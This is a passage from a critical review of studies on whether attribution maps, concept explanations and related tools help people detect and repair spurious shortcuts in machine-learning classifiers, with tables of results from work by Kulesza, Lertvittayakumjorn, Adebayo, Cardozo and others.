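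The advantage depended on a restriction in the program. EluciDebug started with only ten words to avoid overwhelming users. It kept using those ten in the control group, while people with the tools added 34.5 words on average and removed 8.2, which left them with about 36. When the researchers later rebuilt all the classifiers with every word in the labelled messages, the control group scored higher, at 0.94 to 0.87. So the explanations and tools helped people make better use of a few labels, which is valuable when labels are scarce, but people who simply labelled more messages could end up with a better classifier. The control group never did better for the same number of actions, even with the larger vocabulary.

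It isn't clear how much of this benefit came from the explanations, because people received them together with the editing tools. Someone who knows hockey can add "goalie" without seeing any weights. Adding words was the most common kind of edit, and an attribution can't show a word that the model doesn't yet use. A fair test would give one group the tools alone. Such tools have existed since at least 2011, when Burr Settles built a system in which people label words without seeing any explanation.

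Kulesza and colleagues also tested how well people understood the classifier by asking them why it would put 12 short messages in one folder or the other. Those who had used explanations scored 15.8 out of 24, compared with 10.4 in the control group. Most of the difference came from words that happened to occur in the training messages but had no obvious link to a topic. However, only the explanation group had a chart of the classifier's important words in front of them during the test, and they may have read the answers off it. The result shows that people can use an explanation, which is a weaker finding than the researchers' claim that it gave them a better mental model.

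### Switching off parts of a network

A neural network has no list of words that a user can edit, because its internal features respond to combinations of words. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) worked with small convolutional networks that had 30 such features, each sensitive to phrases of two, three or four words. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the phrases in the training data that activated each feature, and showed them as a word cloud. Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and said which class it suggested, if any. If the majority's answer differed from the class the network associated with the feature, the researchers disabled the feature by setting its outgoing weights to zero. They then adjusted the rest of the final layer on the original training data.

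A preliminary experiment tested whether people could judge from the clouds which features were useful. For a network trained on 500 restaurant reviews, disabling the ten features that workers rated best reduced F1 from 0.732 to 0.676. Disabling the ten rated worst raised it to 0.743, a gain well within the variation between training runs. The workers could evidently tell useful features from less useful ones. The method worked less well on a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence. Disabling that network's ten middle-rated features did more damage than disabling its ten best-rated, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the clouds did not accurately represent what those features did.

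In the main experiments, the researchers tried to reduce gender bias and to help networks handle new kinds of text. To measure bias, they calculated the false-positive rate separately for texts that mention men and texts that mention women, then added up how far each rate was from the overall rate. They did the same for false negatives. The two gap columns below show these sums, and lower is better.

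| Classifier and test data | Features disabled | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | 11.3 | 0.250 → 0.163 | 0.338 → 0.149 | 0.950 → 0.934 |
| Abusive or not | 12 | 0.232 → 0.303 | 0.212 → 0.220 | 0.783 → 0.770 |
| Christianity or atheism, newsgroup posts | 14.3 | | | 0.853 → 0.828 |
| The same classifier on web pages | 14.3 | | | 0.731 → 0.799 |
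| Clothing reviews, positive or negative | 6 | | | 0.862 → 0.856 |
| The same classifier on music reviews | 6 | | | 0.695 → 0.701 |

Accuracy improved most clearly on the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected. The network had learned to treat names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider as signs of atheism, and workers could easily see that these had nothing to do with religion. The drop in accuracy on newsgroup posts is only weak evidence against the repair, because names do help classify those posts. On the review data, accuracy had little room to improve, since most of the features were already relevant.

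Of the two attempts to reduce gender bias, the one on biographies narrowed the gaps considerably, even though workers kept features that responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise", which mix gender with real evidence about the job. The same mixture caused more trouble in the abuse classifier, where workers kept features for phrases such as "these girls are terrible" and both gaps widened. Disabling other features may have made the network rely more on those that remained.

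One annotator then went through the abuse classifier again and disabled every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced the gaps to 0.205 and 0.184 but lowered F1 to 0.743. Applying this rule required no human judgement, since a script with a list of gendered words could do it once the attributions had produced the phrases.

### Repair when removal isn't enough

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) applies this kind of repair to more recent image models. Its explanations are concepts, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak", rather than feature attributions. It uses two models, PIP-Net, which represents each concept by a group of similar image patches, and Post-hoc CBM, which uses short text labels.

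Six computer science graduate students marked concepts as spurious in models that separated water birds from land birds and cats from dogs. The bird model could use the background, and the pet model could use whether the scene was indoors or outdoors. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, such as water birds on land. They compared only removing the marked concepts with two ways of retraining afterwards.

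| Worst-group accuracy, % | Original | Concepts removed | Ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, cats and dogs | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

Removal alone made Post-hoc CBM much worse. The researchers suggest that this model, which used only about 10 to 30 concepts, had relied on the shortcut instead of the useful ones. Ordinary retraining was also a problem because it still used the biased training images. In one example, a bird model that had relied on "beach", "harbor" and "forest" relied on "water" and "bamboo" after retraining.

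CBDebug, the paper's own method, changes how much each training image counts. It scores every image on the concepts that the students marked, then trains a second classifier to tell the real pairings of concept scores and class labels from randomly shuffled ones. If $\eta_i$ is the estimated probability that image $i$'s pairing is a shuffled one, the image receives the weight

$$u_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1 - \eta_i}$$

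A water bird on a beach is typical of the real data, so it gets a low weight, while a water bird on grass looks like a shuffled pairing and gets a high weight. CBDebug also adds unwanted backgrounds to some of the low-weight images, which makes the background a less reliable clue to the class.

The gains are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that explanations help people find faults. In the instructions, the researchers warned the students about shortcuts, gave the example of a wolf classifier that relied on snow, and said they had put some potentially spurious concepts into the text model's concept bank. No comparison group tried to diagnose the models without concepts. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, to mark the text concepts instead, worst-group accuracy after CBDebug was 58.3 per cent for birds and 87.5 per cent for pets, close to what the students'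 choices achieved. The results for birds varied widely between sessions, so the differences between the students and GPT-3.5-turbo mean little. Marking "beach" as irrelevant to a bird's species seems to have been easy, with most of the difficulty in the retraining.

Other recent studies let people correct a model in different ways, also without attributions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes an experiment with a real robot arm. Before people demonstrate the task, a template sentence names a feature that the robot is uncertain about, such as a person or a laptop. The experiment tests whether this helps people give demonstrations that better teach the robot the intended goal. In *Editable XAI* (2026), 14 participants created and edited rules, and the researchers trained a model on those rules. Participants then tried to predict the model's outputs, which tests their understanding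 rather than whether they had repaired anything.

### What do the successes have in common?

People could usually name the fault, whether it was snow, the word "Posting" or the name "Keith", but this wasn't enough to repair the abuse classifier. Its workers knew that gender was the problem because the instructions told them not to use gendered terms as an indicator of either class. They still couldn't remove the bias cleanly, because individual features combined gender with abuse. Repair seems to depend on whether the model represents misleading evidence separately from useful evidence. In the newsgroup classifier, each word was a separate feature, so people could delete "Posting" without removing "God".

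Short explanations probably help too, but brevity alone can't explain the pattern. PIP-Net had roughly 100 to 200 concepts, several times as many as Post-hoc CBM, yet removing the marked concepts helped PIP-Net and harmed Post-hoc CBM. Pairs of students also agreed more often about PIP-Net's concepts (97.9 per cent of the time for birds, compared with 51.4 per cent for Post-hoc CBM). Part of that difference may be an artefact, because two people who leave most of a long list unmarked will agree about most of it. Brevity can also have drawbacks, since EluciDebug's ten-word limit made its classifier easy to explain but held back its performance. For larger networks, length becomes a practical obstacle. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that BERT-base, a widely used language network at the time, has 768 features before its final layer, so going through the word clouds once would take about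 25 times as much work.

None of the successful tasks required specialist knowledge. Crowd workers knew what atheism was, and the students knew that a bird's surroundings don't change its species. No experiment here compared people who knew the subject with people who didn't, so the importance of domain knowledge is only a reasonable guess. Expertise also has limited value if the model barely uses the information the expert corrects. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts corrected a model's concepts on individual cases, but few of their corrections changed its prediction.

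How often the fault appears may matter more than any of these. Snow or its absence was relevant to every picture in the wolf experiment, and "Posting" occurred in more than a fifth of the newsgroup posts. FIND partly avoids the problem of rare faults by collecting phrases from the whole training set, so users don't have to find the right example by chance. But its workers had an easier task than someone with no idea what might be wrong with a model, because they knew which classes they were judging and, in the bias experiments, had a warning about gender.

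Any repair task includes a direct way to act on an explanation, but people can find a fault without one. The students in the wolf experiment could not change anything but still identified the snow. For finding a fault, a way to test a suspicion may be more useful. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared summary videos with a tool for querying the behaviour of agents, programs that learn by trial and error. People had to identify the event that triggered an agent's fault. Six users of the query tool revised their first hypothesis, and four of them improved their score while the other two's stayed the same. For repair, easy controls can draw people away from a better remedy. Three people with EluciDebug's word controls labelled no messages, while everyone in the control group labelled at least 56. With the full vocabulary, the control group's labels produced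 the better classifiers.

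## Do people judge a model by its attribution maps or by its predictions?

In the wolf experiment, students had to explain how the classifier told the animals apart, whereas someone testing a model before release can simply check whether its answers are right. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) put people in the tester's position, and they judged most of the faulty models by their wrong answers. One faulty model gave right answers, and for that model the attribution maps affected people's ratings, though not always in the right direction.

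### The models and the questions

The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to recognise ten dog breeds from 350 photographs of each. The 2020 paper reports results for five conditions:

- A sound model, trained on ordinary photographs.
- A spurious-background model, trained on photographs in which each breed always had the same background. Beagles stood in a canyon, pugs on a highway and Great Pyrenees in snow.
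- A model trained on entirely random labels.
- A trained model whose last layer the researchers had re-initialised.
- The sound model again, but with pictures of breeds outside its ten classes, so that every prediction was bound to be wrong.

*Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Adebayo's 2022 doctoral thesis, describes two further conditions. In one, the network's top half was re-initialised. In the other, only 75 per cent of the training photographs had the planted backgrounds. The second condition is probably closer to a real fault, since few real shortcuts hold without exception, but the published ratings don't cover it.

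Each question showed four breeds with the model's predictions and one kind of attribution map (Gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients). Every participant saw each of the seven conditions three times, once with each method and with different pictures each time. The researchers split the 54 people into three groups and changed which method went with which pictures, so that across the groups the same pictures and predictions appeared with all three kinds of map. Differences in ratings between the methods should therefore come from the maps.

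A drawback of the mix of models was that the model got nearly every breed wrong in 12 of the 21 questions. This must have taught participants that they could answer quickly by checking the breed, and it may have made any model with correct answers look good by comparison.

### Wrong answers led people to reject models

The table gives the median ratings on a scale from 1 (definitely not ready for sale) to 5 (definitely ready), with the means in brackets where the paper reports them. The accuracy figures come from Adebayo's thesis.

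| Model | Test accuracy | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 91.0% | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Spurious backgrounds | 99.1% | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
| Random training labels | 11.8% | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

The last row contains a mistake. If the median is 2, at least half of the ratings are 2 or higher, so the mean can't be below 1.5, yet SmoothGrad's reported mean is 1.31. The paper's chart lists Integrated Gradients before SmoothGrad, so someone probably swapped their medians when reading the chart. Either way, participants clearly rejected the model.

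Participants rejected the model mainly because it had named the wrong breed. They also rejected the model with the re-initialised last layer, which was right 9.8 per cent of the time, but they rarely gave a strange attribution map as the reason. The type of map made no significant difference to how they rated this model (p = 0.085).

It made no significant difference for the unfamiliar breeds either (p = 0.109). The 2020 paper reports that wrong predictions led participants not to recommend the model in that condition, but Adebayo's thesis groups it with the spurious backgrounds as a case where ratings varied too widely for a clear conclusion. It is also debatable whether participants were right to reject the model, since the network was sound and was never meant to recognise these dogs.

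These results don't show that people can find mislabelled training data. In the computational test, the researchers flipped only 10 per cent of the labels, and the network trained on that data still classified 88 per cent of its test images correctly, but participants never saw that network. The model they rejected had learned from random labels and did little better than guessing, so they could reject it without knowing anything about the training data.

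One peer reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper objected that earlier work had shown that people rely on predictions and ignore explanations, citing Lai and Tan's 2019 study of deception detection. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* also cites a study in which showing people a model's predictions improved their performance, but explanations had no significant effect. The objection is fair for the models with wrong answers, because a tester who sees a beagle labelled a pug has little need of an attribution map to notice the error.

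The maps might not have helped in those cases anyway. Another reviewer asked whether the map for a wrong prediction explained the predicted class or the correct one. This matters because a map for "pug" on a picture of a beagle could highlight the dog's face and look reasonable. A third reviewer argued that one should explain a model's loss instead of its output to find out why it misclassifies something. The same reviewer argued that the paper's claims should be limited to images.

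### The model that gave right answers

The spurious-background model is the most informative condition because its predictions gave participants almost no reason to reject it. Its 99.1 per cent accuracy came from test photographs with the same planted backgrounds, and participants saw photographs of that kind too. If a model has accuracy $a$ and the pictures are a random sample, the chance of at least one mistake among four is

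$$P(\text{at least one mistake}) = 1 - a^4$$

This gives about 4 per cent for the spurious-background model, 31 per cent for the sound model and nearly 100 per cent for the model trained on random labels. Someone judging only by predictions would have rated the spurious-background model at least as highly as the sound one.

With Gradient and SmoothGrad maps, by contrast, participants rated the faulty model lower than the sound one, by about 1.5 points with Gradient and slightly more with SmoothGrad. For all three methods, the most common reason they gave was that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. The paper calls this a majority, but the percentage scale on its chart has no mark above 40, so it was probably just the most common answer. The abstract's claim that participants "fail to identify defective models using attributions" is too strong for Gradient and SmoothGrad.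 But some people still recommended the faulty model, and participants as a whole rejected it less firmly than the models that gave wrong answers.

With Integrated Gradients, the difference between the two models' ratings was well within chance. People rated the sound model about a point lower than they did with Gradient maps (p < 0.0001), although the pictures and predictions were the same. So the maps clearly influenced people, but Integrated Gradients made them think less of the sound model without helping them recognise the bad one.

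*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) used a different measure of trust and found less influence. People guessed ages with help from a model, and the experiment measured trust by how close their guesses were to the model's predictions. Faulty explanations did not significantly reduce that trust. The two results are compatible, because someone might doubt that a model is ready for sale and still use its answer when they have to make their own guess.

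### Good maps and uncertain decisions

The computational results in the 2020 paper gave no reason to expect that Integrated Gradients would do worst in the human study. The table gives the computational scores on the bird-and-dog network for the three methods that were tested with people. Each method is scored against the plain background mask and against a relaxed mask, which is weighted by the method's own attribution.

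| SSIM with the planted background | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed mask | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Plain mask | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Integrated Gradients had the highest score on both, but it was the only one of the three methods with which people didn't rate the faulty model lower. A map with a high SSIM resembles the mask, but people may still be unable to read it.

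The scores also have problems. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of an image, scored 0.98 against the relaxed mask but only 0.075 against the plain one. A method can score well on the relaxed mask just by being consistent with itself. A peer reviewer called the use of SSIM ad hoc, which seems fair. The comparison also covered only the faulty network, and a sound network's maps might have resembled the masks somewhat too.

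The two parts of the study also used different models and data. The SSIM scores come from a small network with two classes and two backgrounds, while participants judged maps from ResNet-50 with ten of each. The researchers didn't score the maps that participants saw. Those maps probably marked the backgrounds too, since so many participants said the highlighting was in an unexpected place.

Noticing odd highlighting is also different from identifying the fault. A participant could choose "unexpected explanation" because the canyon was bright or because the map was speckled and hard to read. The wolf experiment counted the students who mentioned the snow, but the dog experiment has no such count. The shortcut was also harder to see in the dog experiment, because each question showed four breeds, each with its own background, while the wolf classifier used one shortcut across ten pictures.

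Participants who correctly saw that the model relied on the canyon still had to decide how much this mattered. They had to judge whether the model was ready for customers, but they couldn't try it on a beagle in a living room. A rating of 2 or 3 is understandable given four correct answers and a strange map. So some of the uncertainty may come from the question and not from misunderstanding the map.

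### What a group without maps would have shown

Adebayo's thesis confirms that the experiment had no predictions-only control. This matters most for the spurious-background model, because the pictures themselves could have made testers suspicious. The researchers had pasted dogs onto new scenes, cutting them out along their outlines for one set of photographs and as rectangles for another. A chihuahua against a plain blue sky may look wrong to a tester whatever the map highlights. If people without maps had rated this model 4, the Gradient and SmoothGrad maps would have lowered the rating by about two points, but if they had also rated it 2, the maps would have had no effect. The reasons participants gave make the first outcome more likely, but they are weak evidence because participants had to pick one reason from a list, and two of the options were about the map.

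A control group would also have shown whether Gradient and SmoothGrad maps raised people's opinion of the sound model, or Integrated Gradients maps lowered it. About 30 per cent of participants with Gradient maps and 40 per cent with SmoothGrad maps said the sound model's map highlighted what they expected. They might have approved of the model anyway, since it usually named the right breed.

Other researchers were already using stricter controls in 2020, two years before Adebayo and colleagues added a predictions-only group. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) compared real attributions with a placebo explanation and found that the real attributions were only marginally useful for the decisions in its task.

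### How far does the result extend?

Fifty-four participants were enough to show that SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients led to different ratings of the spurious-background model. Each mean in the first table is based on 54 ratings, one from each participant. The reported test statistic for the spurious-background model implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 point, so each of that model's means has a margin of error of roughly 0.3.

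It is harder to know whether the result applies to other people and models. More than 80 per cent of these university recruits reported experience with machine learning. They have probably heard of models that take shortcuts, so a general group of testers might well do worse. The published ratings also cover only one fully spurious model.

The choice of three methods also limits the findings. The researchers chose them to represent two families, one related to the gradient and the other to the gradient multiplied by the input. Participants didn't see LIME maps, although the researchers had computed them for the bird-and-dog network and LIME had helped the students spot the snow. LIME highlights whole patches, which may be easier to interpret than scattered pixels. The poor result for Integrated Gradients therefore doesn't show that all attribution maps work poorly.

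Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of dogs is a limitation. Many people can tell a pug from a Saint Bernard even without the guide that participants received. It is unclear whether people would rely as much on predictions in a task they know nothing about. A tester who can't read X-rays, for example, wouldn't recognize a wrong diagnosis as a sign of a fault, and might turn to the map or simply trust the model.

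Later work suggests that people often accept a model's wrong answer when they can't easily recognise it as wrong. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023), people judged a question-answering system without enough information to check its answers. They agreed with 89 per cent of its correct predictions and 61 per cent of its incorrect ones. Background information reduced their agreement with the incorrect predictions, but made them more confident when they judged wrongly. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), people followed 89.3 per cent of a model's errors when they saw the most explanatory material, and 75.3 per cent in the other conditions. Neither experiment used dog pictures or attribution maps like those of 2020.

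Relying on the model's output can be reasonable, even in an unfamiliar domain. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested by computer whether attribution maps help to detect wrong classifications of chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, and evaluated 303,768 decisions from each at three sites. Adding a score for how strongly the map concentrated on a chosen part of the chest barely improved an error detector that already used the model's confidence. It raised the area under the curve, a measure of detection on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, by at most 0.011. For the convolutional network, the relation between the map score and correctness reversed between hospitals. Confidence helps to find individual errors, but it can fail to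 reveal a shortcut, because a model that relies on one can be confident and correct on every picture a tester sees.

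## Can attributions reveal a fault the user does not already suspect?

A developer who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can test this without an attribution map by pasting the tag onto other X-rays and seeing whether the predictions change. Attributions would be more valuable if they could reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. The students in the wolf experiment found such a shortcut with LIME, but it was snow, which is easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a tag in the X-rays.

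### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays from five age groups, knee X-rays showing five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted three signals: a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. They added each signal to the images of a single class, such as the pre-puberty hands. The tag and stripes are easy to see, but the blur is so subtle that they call it non-visible.

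They trained small convolutional networks and ResNet-50s on these images. They then used the spurious score to confirm that the faulty networks relied on a planted signal and that the sound networks did not rely on any of the three planted signals.

They then compared attribution maps by computer. Let $E_f(x)$ be the map for model $f$ and image $x$, where $f_s$ is a faulty model and $f_n$ is a sound one. Let $x^+$ be the same image with the signal added, $G$ a mask that marks only the signal, and $S$ the similarity of two maps, measured with SSIM.

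| Measure | Formula | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | $S(E_{f_s}(x^+),\, G)$ | The faulty model's map picks out the signal when it is in the picture |
| Cause for concern | $S(E_{f_s}(x),\, E_{f_n}(x))$ | On clean pictures, the faulty model's map looks like a sound model's, so nothing warns the user |
| False alarm | $S(E_{f_n}(x^+),\, E_{f_s}(x^+))$ | When the signal is in the picture, the sound model's map looks like the faulty model's |
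| False alarm against the mask | $S(E_{f_n}(x^+),\, G)$ | The sound model's map picks out a signal that the model doesn't rely on |

These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
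| Tag: false alarm against the mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. By that standard, the faulty models' maps marked the tag fairly well and the blur badly. The researchers report similar results for the stripes and the tag.

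The blur result agrees with other work. According to Adebayo and colleagues, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, a 2021 paper by Yilun Zhou and colleagues, also found several methods ineffective for signals that people can't readily see. But in a second table for blurred hand X-rays, in the appendix of the 2022 paper, a measure labelled SISM-GT ranges from 0.49 to 0.92. The label seems to stand for the same comparison as known-signal detection, and the researchers don't explain the difference. Even if a map marked the whole background, the user would still have to work out that blur was the reason.

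### What the scores can and can't show

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unsuspected tag, but their cause-for-concern scores are poor support for this. The scores were below 0.4 for three of the four methods, so on clean X-rays the faulty models' maps looked quite different from the sound models' maps. It isn't clear that the tag caused this difference, though, because two sound networks with different starting weights might also produce different maps, and the paper doesn't compare two such networks.

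The researchers also point out that the false-alarm scores are mostly higher than the cause-for-concern scores, and infer that the methods raise false alarms more readily than they warn of real faults. They seem to interpret the cause-for-concern score backwards, because a low score means that the maps differ, which ought to make a warning more likely.

Their conclusion about clean pictures is probably still right, for a simpler reason. The engineer can't see that her network's maps differ from a sound network's, because she has no sound network to compare it with, and nothing in a map of an untagged hand would make her think of tags.

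The measures also fail to separate whether the user suspects the signal from whether the signal is in the picture. Someone who has never thought about tags can still notice that the map marks the letters on a tagged X-ray. The students in the wolf experiment were in roughly this position. The cause-for-concern measure covers only the worst case, in which none of the pictures the user inspects contains the signal. An unsuspecting user's chance of finding the fault therefore depends heavily on which pictures she has. She would soon come across a tagged hand in the training images, but a test set from another hospital might contain none. The map must also be computed for the right class. If the tag goes with pre-puberty hands, Adebayo and colleagues advise using that class.

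The evidence on false alarms is more convincing. When the researchers added a tag that a sound network didn't rely on, its maps still resembled the tag mask, with SSIM scores of 0.46 to 0.61 for hands. For dogs, the sound models' gradient maps matched the mask better (0.76) than the faulty models' did (0.71). Some of this resemblance may come from empty space, since a small tag's mask and a sparse attribution map are both almost entirely blank, and matching blank areas raise SSIM. But this applies equally to the known-signal scores, so the useful measure is the gap between the two sets of scores, which for hands is only 0.09 with Gradient and 0.21 with Integrated Gradients.

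A high known-signal score can mislead. Guided Backpropagation had the best score for the tag, but its maps from sound and faulty models were also more alike than any other method's. Since its maps barely change when researchers re-initialise a network's upper layers, it may highlight the tag mainly because the tag has sharp edges.

### A study with and without a warning

To find out whether any of this matters to users, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers. Of these, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 50 had "major familiarity" with the field, and the other 99 had little or none. One of the two groups received a warning about possible spurious signals, and the other didn't. Participants used the five-point scale of the 2020 experiment to rate whether they would recommend each model. Besides the predictions-only control, there were three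 kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad attribution maps.
- TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept such as "floppy ears" or "tag". The user supplies pictures of the concept, a simple classifier finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them from other pictures, and TCAV computes how the class score changes along that direction.
- Influence functions, which rank the training images by how much each one affects the network's loss on the picture in question.

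Computer tests had already suggested that TCAV and influence functions also depend on the user knowing what to look for. On the hand X-rays, TCAV detected the tag when the researchers tested for one, but the scores for clinical concepts such as the wrist showed no detectable sign of the fault. Influence functions returned more tagged training images when given a tagged X-ray, so the user had to pick a tagged X-ray first. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

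The table gives the median ratings. A dagger marks the results that the paper reports as statistically significant.

| | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4† | 4† | 3† | 3 |
| TCAV | 4† | 3 | 3† | 2† |
| Influence functions | 3† | 3 | 3† | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The significance marks appear to come from comparing each explanation's mean rating with the control group's. Two means can differ even when the medians are equal, which would explain why SmoothGrad and TCAV have a mark for the sound model without a warning. The paper gives no means, p-values or group sizes for these comparisons, so a reader can't tell whether those two means were above or below the control group's.

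### Did SmoothGrad help?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions do not reveal an unsuspected fault, because participants given SmoothGrad did not conclusively reject the faulty model. Their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, with or without a warning. Only participants given both TCAV and a warning rated the model lower. Requiring conclusive rejection is a sensible standard for a company, since a tester who can't decide probably won't stop a release.

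However, the researchers also write that an effective explanation should make users less likely to recommend a faulty model. By that standard, SmoothGrad and the other two explanations all worked for people without a warning. The median was 4 in the control group and 3 with each explanation, and all three differences were significant. This supports a more modest conclusion than the title's "may be ineffective". The explanations reduced people's confidence in a faulty model that they had no particular reason to suspect, but not enough to make them reject it.

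A lower rating for the faulty model could also mean that people had become more suspicious of every model, which we can check against their ratings of the sound model. People with influence functions and no warning gave both models a 3, so they seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the models apart. People with SmoothGrad rated the sound model one point higher than the faulty one, with or without a warning. The control group gave both models the same median rating without a warning, and rated the faulty model one point higher with a warning. This suggests that SmoothGrad helped people somewhat to tell the models apart.

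The same comparison weakens the case that TCAV was the only explanation that worked after a warning. Warned TCAV users rated the sound model 3 and the faulty one 2, while warned SmoothGrad users rated them 4 and 3, so the gap was one point in both groups. TCAV users rated both models lower, which put their rating of the faulty one below the middle of the scale.

Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support much more than this. If 51 per cent of a group answer 3 or lower, the median is 3, but if a few of them change to 4, the median becomes 4. The paper reports no test of whether the gap between the sound and faulty models differed between explanations. Its null results are also hard to interpret. After a warning, SmoothGrad users rated the faulty model a point lower than the control group did, but the difference was not significant. If each of the eight combinations of explanation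 and warning had a separate group of 25 people, and ratings varied as much as in the 2020 experiment, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 points and would often have missed a smaller one. The design mixed within-subjects and between-subjects comparisons, so the actual chance of detecting these differences could be higher.

It is also unclear how specific the warning was. Adebayo and colleagues say in one place that it mentioned "potential spurious signals" and in another that it gave participants prior knowledge of the signal. Telling people that models sometimes take shortcuts is a much weaker hint than telling them to check the tag. If the TCAV chart had a bar for the planted signal, the experimenters had also shown users what to suspect, and users only had to read the answer from the chart.

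As in the 2020 experiment, participants gave reasons for their ratings, but the paper doesn't report how many named the signal. The study is therefore better evidence about people's decisions than about whether attributions revealed the fault to them.

### A classifier in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the computational measures because the scores are hard to interpret and different kinds of explanation need different units. A heat map's score therefore can't be compared with that of a list of training examples. To demonstrate the problem, they created artificial explanations for a toy task of telling hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the planted signal. One was an oracle heat map, which marked the stripe or its usual place if the model was faulty, and marked the shape if the model was sound. Another was pure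 noise.

| | Oracle heat map | Random heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| Cause for concern | 0.991 | 0.996 |
| False alarm | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| Explainer Divergence Score | 0.823 | 0.512 |

By the first three measures, noise scores almost as well as a perfect map. This is a serious objection, though it may partly reflect how Cardozo and colleagues computed SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues found that two images of random noise had an SSIM below 0.00023, so noise should not score 0.965 against a clean mask. SSIM contains small constants that prevent division by zero, and if the values in the maps are small compared with those constants, any two maps will score as similar. The two groups may have scaled their maps differently. Either way, a score such as 0.65 is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless map would score on the same images.

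Their alternative, the Explainer Divergence Score, treats the user's task as a classification problem. For each planted signal, they train 100 faulty and 100 sound networks that differ in their starting weights. They generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind and train a classifier to tell which explanations come from faulty networks. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations of new images, generated from the remaining 60 networks, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

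The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both kinds of explanation, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}(P_{\text{sound}}, P_{\text{faulty}}) + \varepsilon$$

$D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the extra loss from using an imperfect classifier. If $\varepsilon$ were negligible, the loss would directly measure how much information the explanations contain about the fault. In practice it usually wasn't, so Cardozo and colleagues use accuracy instead.

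With the oracle heat map, the classifier's accuracy depended on the type of picture. It was right about 96 per cent of the time on striped pictures from the stripe's own class and 90 per cent of the time on striped pictures from the other class. On unstriped pictures from the other class, it was right 49 per cent of the time, because the oracle map is the same for both models there. It was right 94 per cent of the time on unstriped pictures from the stripe's own class, but only because the oracle map marks where the stripe would have been, which a real map might not do.

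Cardozo and colleagues then applied the score to real methods, including Integrated Gradients, using simple computer-generated shapes. They conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about a planted fault, but in forms that people often can't perceive. The score can support only the first claim, because the experiment used a classifier in place of human users.

The classifier also has an advantage over an engineer, who has not seen the signal before. It learns from labelled explanations of 140 networks, half of them with the same signal used in the test. A high score therefore shows that the maps contain evidence of the fault, which is compatible with participants in the 2022 study failing to act on it.

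### Maps that highlight whatever stands out

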